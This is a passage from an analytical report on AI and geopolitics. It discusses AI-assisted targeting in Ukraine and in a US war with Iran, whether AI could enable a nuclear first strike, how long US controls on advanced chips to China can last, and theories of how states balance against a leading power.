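If the officer considers a mistaken strike nine times as bad as a correct strike is good, the probability that the strike is correct has to exceed 90 percent to justify it. If the ratio is 99 to one, the probability has to exceed 99 percent. A model can estimate that probability, although the estimate will be wrong if the data are out of date, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give a correct strike and a mistaken one.

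Faster prediction also makes judgment a larger share of the remaining work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. If AI made the gathering ten times as fast, the whole job would take about 13 percent of the original time, with analysis making up about a quarter of that. Even if gathering took no time, the job would still take 3 percent of the original time unless analysis also became faster.

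Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex, because they will need more people and procedures to manage data and judgment. They also expect enemies to attack that data and judgment. For these reasons, they think quick robotic wars and sudden shifts in military power are unlikely.

Their argument is weaker when applied to agents, which do more than predict. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, describe a shift from passive tools to systems that choose and carry out courses of action. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* predicts that agents will cut decision times from days to minutes and allow much smaller staffs, but only if armed forces replace a staff system that dates from Napoleon. An agent told to find and rank an enemy's air defences has to judge which reports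 to trust and when to stop looking, though these are smaller judgments than deciding what the war is for.

AI has improved fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, and war provides few of them. A commander may learn within minutes whether a missile hit a building but never learn whether the strike shortened the war. But human judgment limits the pace of war only as long as governments require it, because a state could let AI agents decide and accept more mistakes in exchange for speed.

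### AI in combat: Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, some small attack drones use AI to find their targets when jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot, as Lindsay explains in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, one hit would take fewer than two drones on average, instead of five to ten. This is strong evidence that AI changed the results of individual attacks, but Russia uses similar guidance, and neither side broke the stalemate with it. Russia took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025.

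The United States used AI on a much larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. A user can pick one, compare the aircraft and missiles available, and order the strike from the same screen. Anthropic's Claude, which runs inside Maven, helped planners sort information and rank targets. The public record is incomplete. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), it is unclear exactly how US forces used the system.

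The more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day were ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in 38 days. CFR's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* instead counts 13,000 American and Israeli strikes combined in the first month, so the American share is uncertain. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the opening days of Israel's bombing of Gaza hit only about half as many targets as the opening days of the Iran campaign.

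AI was probably not the only reason for the pace, since planners usually choose many of the targets for an opening attack in advance. Exercises in 2023 and 2024 provide better evidence of Maven's effect. In them, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and badly damaged its forces, but did not defeat the country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted over 1,300 missiles and more than 4,400 drone attacks launched by Iran before a ceasefire in April. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) cites an estimate by US intelligence officials that up to half of Iran's drones may have survived. Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) called the deal under negotiation that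 summer "a draw at best". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz in late November.

Choosing targets was no longer the main constraint on the campaign. The US Army used up its stock of one type of precision missile, and CFR expects the United States to need years to replace the advanced missiles it fired. By July, the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

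No one knows how the campaign would have gone without AI. There is good evidence that AI increased the number of targets struck, but none that it changed the outcome. The war is a reason to doubt that a lead in AI brings political control, because the United States had an enormous lead over Iran in AI and nearly everything else. It is weaker evidence about far more capable systems, since Maven mostly sped up a familiar kind of air campaign.

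On the first day, a US missile also hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 156 people according to O'Connor and more than 170 according to Klare. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that its use had changed. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument would predict this kind of mistake. Officials told the *New York Times* that the likely cause was human error, not new technology. A better model using the same maps could have made the same mistake, and faster targeting multiplies such errors. If 1 percent of 13,000 targets were wrong, 130 strikes would be mistaken.

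Maven also shows how slowly a lead in AI models reaches the armed forces. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 but made the system a formal, long-term programme only in March 2026. That year Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful use", including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using the model. An official admitted that the Pentagon could not easily switch to another model, because connecting one to classified networks takes a lot of work. A state can therefore have the world's best AI companies even if its armed forces cannot use their best models.

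### What it would take to disarm a nuclear rival

Iran had no nuclear weapons. Against a rival that has them, a leader would also need to prevent retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to make this possible, and explained their reasoning in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A nuclear state is secure if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. An attacker could try to destroy all those weapons at once, disable the networks that control them, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

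Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites used to detect wakes on the surface. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single one could be catastrophic for the attacker.

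Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for these trucks, and could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to bomb. But netting over roads and dummy trucks would make the search harder, and neither requires advanced AI.

The attacker's problem is that it needs near-perfect results everywhere at once. If it has a chance p of destroying each of n independent targets, its chance of destroying them all is

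pⁿ.

An attacker that has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 submarines and launchers has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.95 percent chance against each. These figures assume that failures are independent, but real failures would not be, because one good deception could save many launchers at once. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation to find out whether it would work.

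Missile defence could intercept some of the surviving missiles, but it would have to track perhaps hundreds of them travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite an American plan that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Countermeasures are cheaper because a decoy costs less than an interceptor and the retaliating state only has to leave the attacker in doubt.

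Winter-Levy considers hacking of command networks the biggest uncertainty. Some states have prepared for the possibility that their forces lose contact with their leaders, which a successful attack could cause. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed.

How much certainty an attacker needs depends partly on politics. If an attack on 300 warheads had a 99 percent chance of destroying each, three would survive on average. Most academic theorists think the prospect of losing even a few cities would deter any sane government. US policy has long placed more value on limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. AI could therefore make an American threat more believable even if it didn't make a perfect first strike possible.

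### The case that AI could break deterrence

The opposing case predates the current AI boom. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argued that widespread sensors and large-scale data analysis were making even submarines and mobile missiles vulnerable. Pimpale (2026) adds an economic argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that disarming a rival is physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s by automating the engineering and paperwork. A lagging country without such AI would still pay the old prices for countermeasures.

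The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar spent by the other. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defence would win easily if AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, but that is a hundredfold cut. The tenfold cut that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two weapons equally expensive, and decoys would then give the missile the advantage again.

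Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. Research and administration make up about 50 percent of spending at one of the two rocket companies Pimpale examines and about 70 percent at the other. If AI made this work free and changed nothing else, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. Pimpale expects further savings because the prices of parts also include the cost of a lot of engineering work. That is plausible, but materials, factory work, testing and launches would still cost money.

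These physical steps also take time, however good the software is.

| Task | What better software could do quickly | What takes years |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Combine signals from existing sensors | Building radar and laser satellites, underwater drones and seabed sensors |
| Follow mobile launchers | Search existing satellite images | Launching enough satellites to watch without gaps |
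| Stop surviving missiles | Predict flight paths and recognise decoys | Building and launching interceptors, then testing them |
| Disable command networks | Find flaws in software | Little construction, but some bunkers are too deep to destroy |

Missile defence needs the most construction. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of success, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to about 96 percent, but would use up all 44 on 11 warheads. Pimpale's solution includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. SpaceX took more than six years to get about 9,000 working Starlink satellites into orbit. At its 2025 pace of roughly 3,000 satellites a year, launching 100,000 interceptors would take about 33 years. Bigger rockets could greatly shorten that, but rivals would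 see the system going up and could add decoys, missiles or ways of delivering a bomb that avoid space.

A breakthrough in analysing data that the leader already collects would be much harder for rivals to notice. Winter-Levy concedes that such a breakthrough could open a dangerous gap before rivals adapted. Pimpale points out that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison, where a surprise attack could destroy them without the help of new satellites. Submarines at sea could still retaliate, so China would be more exposed than Russia, which has roughly twice as many missile submarines.

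The leader would also have to trust the analysis enough to risk its own cities on it. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) warns that people tend to overestimate a new technology early on and miss its errors. The scholar Edward Geist argues that AI may improve deception, and so help the side that hides more than the side that searches. A leader could therefore be most confident that it can find a rival's weapons when the rival has learned to deceive it.

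## How long control over advanced chips can last

Chips are the hardest part of an AI system for a rival to copy, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones from China. Much of the case that AI is exceptional depends on that effort, because if followers can reproduce a model within months, withholding the hardware to train and run it may be the only way to make a lead last. Skeptics answer that states have lost control of other strategic goods.

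The United States can try to control access to advanced chips because their supply chain has several chokepoints, stages with so few producers that those producers can deny others access.

### From lithography to data centres

Chip-making starts with lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon disc, or wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the machine generates by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. Each has over 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million, and the Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019. ASML also sells at least 90 percent of immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the next-best kind. These figures come from *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report in which Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia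 Torres argue for tighter controls.

Chip factories use these machines to make processors. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the leading AI processors. The process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the best process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits 113 million.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. The Chinese company CXMT has only begun to mass-produce it. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024.

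Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market for finished processors. It reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend.

Most of these chips end up in data centres that American companies own or rent. This is the hardest stage to control, because a Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in Singapore or Malaysia without importing any.

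Washington therefore needs help from at least the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which makes other essential tools and materials. It can also pressure them through a rule that extends US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's light sources, for example, come from Cymer, a company in California.

### How to test a chokepoint

Seven things largely determine how long a chokepoint lasts:

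- the number of suppliers, since each one is another company or government that might sell
- substitutes, which may be worse or more expensive but good enough
- stockpiles, which delay the effect of an embargo
- smuggling, which is easier when the goods are small and valuable
- the unity of the coalition, especially if some members sell a lot to the target
- the time the target needs to build its own supply
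- the target's means of retaliation.

Stockpiles are the easiest to put a number on. If the target uses more each month than it can still obtain, the time until it runs short is

stockpile / (monthly use − monthly supply from elsewhere).

An embargo works if it achieves its aim before the target can build its own supply. An embargo that holds for only a few years can still succeed if those are the years that matter.

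### Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc

The longest precedent is CoCom, a committee that lasted from 1949 to 1994. Through it, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld from the Soviet bloc both military technology and dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, draw three lessons from CoCom for the chip controls.

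Control lists tend to grow. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States pushed its allies to restrict even personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. American controls on chips have also grown, with major expansions in 2023 and 2024. Longer lists are harder to enforce and give allies more reason to cheat.

Controls also lose force when the target gets much of the technology anyway. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal it. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years in about a decade.

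Controls also cause quarrels between allies. The Japanese company Toshiba refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. Toshiba then sold its own, with help from a Norwegian company, and Soviet shipyards used them to make much quieter submarine propellers.

But the controls probably did delay Soviet progress. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export-control effort, estimated in 1978 that they contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Mountain had an interest in that conclusion, but the economist Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet technology imports, also thought CoCom had "probably" been an important constraint. CoCom worked best in the 1960s, when its list of controlled goods was short.

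Lind and Mastanduno expect export controls to work less well on China than they did on the Soviet Union. Soviet factories were bad at using the technology that spies and smugglers obtained, because managers had to meet production quotas and gained little by innovating. Chinese firms took foreign know-how in solar panels and batteries and came to dominate both industries. China is also the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, while trade with the whole Soviet bloc was never more than a tenth of any CoCom member's total.

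The comparison does not account for how long the controls needed to last. A delay of two to five years could not decide a contest that lasted four decades, but it could cover most of the decisive period in AI if that period lasts only a few years.

### Rubber, oil and rare earths

In 1941 and 1942, the United States and Japan each cut the other off from a vital material, with opposite results. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off about 90 percent of America's supply of natural rubber. The United States had stockpiled about a million tons and was using about 600,000 tons a year, which gave it some 20 months to find a replacement. American output of synthetic rubber rose from less than 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 tons in 1944. Chemists already knew how to make it, and the country had a large oil and chemical industry that could build the plants.

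The United States succeeded in cutting off Japan's oil during the Second World War, but it took a naval blockade. Until the embargo of summer 1941, the United States had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil. Japan had roughly two years' supply in storage, and its program for making fuel from coal produced less than a tenth of what the government had planned. The embargo was one of the reasons Japan went to war and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. American submarines then sank its tankers, and by 1945 almost no oil was arriving and its navy and air force could barely operate. This precedent is worrying for the chip controls because the most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade.

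China controls the supply of rare earths, the metals in the strong magnets that motors and missiles need. In 2010 it mined more than 95 percent of the world's supply, and it reportedly stopped shipments to Japan during a dispute over an arrested fishing captain. Prices soared, manufacturers learned to use less, and Japan financed an Australian producer. Then Chinese supply returned and prices collapsed, which ruined many of the new mining projects. Fifteen years after the dispute, China still refined about 90 percent of the world's supply.

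A state can keep its chokepoint even after openly threatening to cut off supply if it goes back to selling cheaply, because buyers then lose their reason to develop alternatives. A lasting embargo encourages buyers to develop them, and American policy gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

Rare earths also give China a way to retaliate that the Soviet Union never had. In April 2025, the United States restricted sales to China of chip-design software and of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with earlier controls. That month, China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths, and some car factories soon ran short of rare-earth magnets. By August, the United States had again allowed sales of the software and the H20, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals, according to Lind and Mastanduno.

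### Older machines and the race to build new ones

China's factories make advanced chips without EUV by using immersion DUV machines to expose the most critical layers two, three or four times. This is slow, and small errors in lining up the exposures ruin many chips. According to American Enterprise Institute figures, SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, and as few as 20 percent of the chips work. At that rate, a factory has to process four times as many wafers to get the same number of working chips as one where 80 percent work.

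Most of the machines came legally from ASML. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies acquired close to 90 of the 129 immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2024. This was possible because the coalition acted slowly. The United States announced its controls in October 2022, but the Netherlands did not extend its own to all the relevant machines until September 2024.

This stockpile differs from a stockpile of rubber because the machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion machines to leading Chinese chipmakers and servicing the ones they already have. A servicing ban would hurt current production far more than a ban on new sales, although Chinese factories have begun preparing for it with independent engineers and second-hand parts. The Dutch may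 also have less reason to resist now. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

Chinese companies have made much faster progress with other tools. Chinese chip factories bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. The domestic share of lithography equipment was 18 percent, mostly for older kinds of chip. A state-owned company has begun making immersion lithography machines, but it planned only about five for 2026, while ASML ships about 130 in a typical year. Many of the critical parts come from Japan, so further export controls could stop production.

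The EUV program is at a much earlier stage. A prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory has produced EUV light since early 2025 but had not made any chips by August 2026. The government aims to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. One Chinese team has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, whereas ASML's production machines deliver about 600. A start-up that showed another light source in October promised commercial use within three to five years, but experts doubted that China could build a viable machine within a decade, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026).

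ASML's history is a reason for caution about the earlier dates. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chipmakers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019. China should be faster, because it knows that the method works and has hired former ASML engineers. If it took half as long as ASML did, counting from early 2025, its first commercial EUV chips would arrive around 2034.

| Chinese substitute | Position in 2026 | Target or forecast |
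|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | About five planned for the year | About 20 in 2027 |
| EUV machine | Produces light but no chips | 2028 (official), 2030 (people close to the project), mid-2030s or later (outside experts) |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT reaching about 30,000 wafers a month | About 100,000 wafers a month in 2028 |
| LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking circuits to make up for larger transistors | Announced | First Ascend chip in 2030 |

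Chinese companies have missed such dates before. The toolmaker SMEE announced an immersion machine in 2023 that no factory ever used. But Huawei surprised American observers the same year by releasing a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC. SMIC made the chip on imported machines, so it proved that China could get more out of foreign equipment but didn't prove that China could do without it.

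### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so Epoch converts both totals into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, about 26 times as much.

Memory is Huawei's biggest constraint. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 depend on newly smuggled memory. The remaining 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. Chinese firms bought more than ten million stacks of foreign memory before the ban took effect, but Epoch expects them to use up the last of it in 2026.

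This resolves an apparent disagreement with Fedasiuk and Torres, who warn that China's DUV machines can print millions of advanced processors. They are probably right, but a processor without enough fast memory sits idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly.

To see what Huawei could sustain without stockpiles or smuggling, Epoch counts only chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's advantage in total computing is then the product of two ratios:

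total advantage = advantage in usable memory × advantage in computing per unit of memory.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The gap in memory should therefore shrink by a factor of more than six in two years as China's memory makers catch up. But the total gap should only halve, because Nvidia's chips should improve much faster than Huawei's. If Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte stayed at 2.7 times, the total gap would fall to about 30 times. Most of the expected advantage in 2028 therefore comes from continued progress at Nvidia and TSMC, which the controls only protect.

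The decline from 200 to 100 times also partly reflects what Epoch counts. With every source of memory included, the gap in 2026 is only about 26 times. If Huawei found no replacement for its stockpile and went back to high-bandwidth memory for all its chips, as its plans suggest, this gap would grow to about 100 times by 2028.

If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 percent of Nvidia's. But the memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Using slower memory in more chips would be easier than smuggling that much.

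The forecast also depends on Nvidia's plans. Nvidia is reducing the memory in one future product because of shortages, and reports suggest that some of its newest systems will arrive late. If its advantage per gigabyte reached only 4.5 times instead of 9, the total gap in 2028 would be about 50 times. China has other chip designers besides Huawei, but they would draw on the same scarce memory. None of these adjustments brings Huawei close to Nvidia before 2030. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

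### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Chinese developers also use Nvidia's chips. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) adds that lawmakers also worry about chips reaching China through companies in South-East Asia. Huang said that Nvidia had stopped selling to one of these companies, Megaspeed of Singapore, after it blocked some inspections, but that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that two bills to tighten controls on chip exports have bipartisan support.

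Nobody knows how much smuggling there is. Journalists found about $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in 2025. That is less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single recent quarter, but the chips matter much more to China. A leading Nvidia chip sells for roughly $40,000, so $1 billion buys about 25,000 of them. If each were as powerful as two to four H100s, they would add 50,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, up to about a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output. The true total could be several times higher, since investigators find only some of the smuggled chips.

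Renting is harder to measure and was legal for years. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) describes reports that ByteDance and Alibaba lease Nvidia chips in Singapore and Malaysia, and a new American rule that appears designed to stop companies headquartered in China from getting chips this way. Such a rule is hard to enforce because a data centre's owner may not know who is behind a customer. But rented chips are easier to cut off than smuggled ones, since the supplier can end access at any time.

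The United States has also allowed Nvidia to sell China a fairly powerful chip, but China has mostly declined to buy it. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could export its H200, which is better than the H20 but weaker than Nvidia's best chip. By mid-May 2026 Chinese companies had bought none, because their government would not let them. In July Beijing prepared to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that by August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, though the United States would have let each buy up to 100,000. Nvidia's sales forecast in November still included no revenue from China, according to *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026).

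China is giving up a lot of computing power in the short term. Washington approved sales to ten companies, which could have bought a million H200s at 100,000 each. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so a million of them would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026. The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received would provide about 2 percent as much as Huawei's output.

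Brookings attributes the refusal mainly to distrust. Washington allowed the H20, banned it and then allowed it again within a few months, so a company that built its systems around the H200 could lose its supply just as suddenly. Each H200 bought would also take a sale from Huawei, whose chips improve partly because Chinese developers use them and find their faults. China likewise kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market until its own card network could compete.

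But the refusal is only partial. Beijing has told companies to keep most of the H200s they buy outside the mainland, where they can still use them, and it makes exceptions when shortages become too severe. China therefore seems willing to accept several years of slower AI progress to build its own chip industry. If its government had expected superintelligence by 2028, it would probably have bought the million chips.

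### Training one model and running many

Despite the controls, Chinese labs have trained models that are months behind the best American ones. This is possible because training takes many chips for a limited time, and a country can concentrate the chips it has. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia chips, each about as fast at arithmetic as an H100. A training run 50 times as large would take the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to finish in the same time, or 12 percent of Huawei's 2026 output.

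Huawei's chips are less useful for training than this comparison suggests. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software has improved less than its hardware, and half of its 2026 chips have slow memory that suits them mainly to reading the user's input, one stage of running a model. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia chips, which shows that a lab can do a lot with limited American hardware. Some people cite R1 as proof that export controls failed or even encouraged innovation, but it does not show that a lab can do without American hardware.

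Running a model is different, because every copy occupies chips for as long as it runs. Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes, so storing one copy takes 15 Huawei chips with 96 gigabytes of Chinese-made memory each, or five Nvidia chips with 288 gigabytes each. The 240,000 Huawei chips of this type expected in 2026 could hold about 16,000 copies, while Nvidia's output for the year could hold about 1.2 million. Each copy can serve many users at once, and Nvidia's chips would serve them faster.

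A follower that matches the leader's training runs has even fewer chips left over. If the leader has C₁ chips, the follower has C₂ and each uses T of them for training, the ratio of the chips they have left is

(C₁ − T) / (C₂ − T).

Suppose the leader has seven million chips and the follower one million, roughly the ratio between American and Chinese firms' shares of the world's AI computing power. If each trains a model on 300,000 chips, the leader has 6.7 million left and the follower 700,000, so the leader can run almost ten times as many copies. If training takes 900,000 chips, the leader can run 61 times as many. The follower could then build an excellent model but would have very little capacity to run it.

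Fedasiuk and Torres write that Chinese labs lack the computing power to serve their models to the global public. Publishing a model's weights partly solves this problem, because customers can then run the model on their own hardware. This is probably one reason so many Chinese labs do it. The labs also try to get more out of each chip, and they train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation.

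The shortage may ease sooner for running models than for training them. Producing an answer depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and on that measure Nvidia's advantage is expected to fall to 32 times by 2028 instead of 100. If Huawei's best 2026 chip costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it also offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's, but Huawei cannot make enough of them.

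The number of copies of a model that a state can run matters more for some uses than for others. A government that wants a model to advise a few hundred officials needs very few copies. But if AI systems do most of the work in software, research or cyber operations, a state with ten times as many chips could put ten times as many AI workers on a problem.

### Whether control will last long enough

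Skeptics are probably right that control over advanced chips will weaken over time, as such controls usually do, and it is unlikely to last for several decades. China has stockpiled, smuggled, found substitutes and retaliated, while the countries imposing the controls have moved slowly and made exceptions. China's memory and toolmaking industries are growing fast because the controls guarantee them customers.

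But a chokepoint that will eventually fail can still hold for years. EUV lithography passes more of the seven tests than rubber or most of CoCom's list did. It has one supplier, its only substitute is expensive, and a machine with 100,000 parts is harder to smuggle than a box of chips. China has been without it since 2019 and probably won't make chips with it in quantity before the early 2030s. Together with the shortage of memory, this makes a large American advantage in computing power likely until at least 2030.

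The gap could even grow for a few years. Chinese firms still have about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, partly because China bought many Nvidia chips before the controls tightened. Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled and Chinese firms got 4 percent of the new ones, their share would fall from 10 to 7 percent, and a second such doubling would lower it to 5.5 percent.

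Whether the controls last long enough depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to upset the balance between states. If that happens before about 2030, the controls will probably still be working. If it happens in the late 2030s, China may well have its own EUV machines and plenty of memory, and CoCom will look like a much better precedent. Between those dates, the outcome depends on engineering projects whose completion dates nobody can forecast to within a few years.

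Even effective controls may not give the leader sole possession of the most advanced AI. Amodei's unipolar world depended on China being unable to get millions of chips. Nvidia alone will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so if China had 10 percent of the world's computing power, it would have the equivalent of more than two million H100s. Those chips would belong to many competing companies, but the Chinese government could pool them if it believed the stakes were high enough. The controls are therefore more likely to leave China with a few very capable systems than with none.

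The decision to keep the controls is also less secure than the technology behind them. The US government itself granted licences for the H200 that would have allowed China to more than double its supply of new AI chips in a year. That increase didn't happen because Beijing refused to buy the chips.

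## Whether other states balance against the leader

China's government turned down chips that its companies badly needed, partly to make them less dependent on the United States. If many states made sacrifices like that, an American lead in AI would be harder to turn into dominance. Skeptics often expect such resistance because powerful states have provoked it before. But political scientists have checked that expectation against a long historical record and found that states resist a leader much less reliably than the famous European cases suggest.

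### Balancing against power or against threat

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz developed the best-known version of the theory. Waltz wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that "as nature abhors a vacuum, so international politics abhors unbalanced power." Even if a dominant state acts with restraint, weaker states can't be sure that it always will, so some build up their own strength and others form alliances. Waltz's examples are the reactions to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler.

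Waltz considered unipolarity the least durable arrangement, partly because dominant states weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. But Waltz conceded that the theory predicts only that a balance will return, not when. This is a serious limitation in a dispute about AI, because if a balance would take 30 years to return, it would come too late to help rivals of a leader that can make its position permanent in five.

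Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats, not against power alone. He set out this "balance of threat" theory in a 1985 article and a 1987 book, according to the Fletcher Security Review. How threatening a state looks depends on its total strength, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. Walt's theory explains the Cold War better than Waltz's version does. The United States and its allies were far richer than the Soviet bloc, so states that cared only about power should have sided with Moscow. Western Europe and Japan sided with Washington because Soviet forces were closer and looked more dangerous.

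If Waltz is right, a large American lead in AI will provoke resistance however the United States behaves. If Walt is right, the reaction depends on whether AI gives the United States new ways to attack and whether the country seems likely to use them. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, Walt (2026) wrote that nobody should be surprised at how the world was reacting to President Trump's threats.

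States can also join the stronger side instead of balancing against it, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Waltz and Walt thought this was rare. Randall Schweller disagreed in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), arguing that states often join the stronger side for gain, not only out of fear. Italy, for example, entered the Second World War in June 1940, when Germany had nearly beaten France and Mussolini wanted a share of the spoils.

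### How often balancing fails

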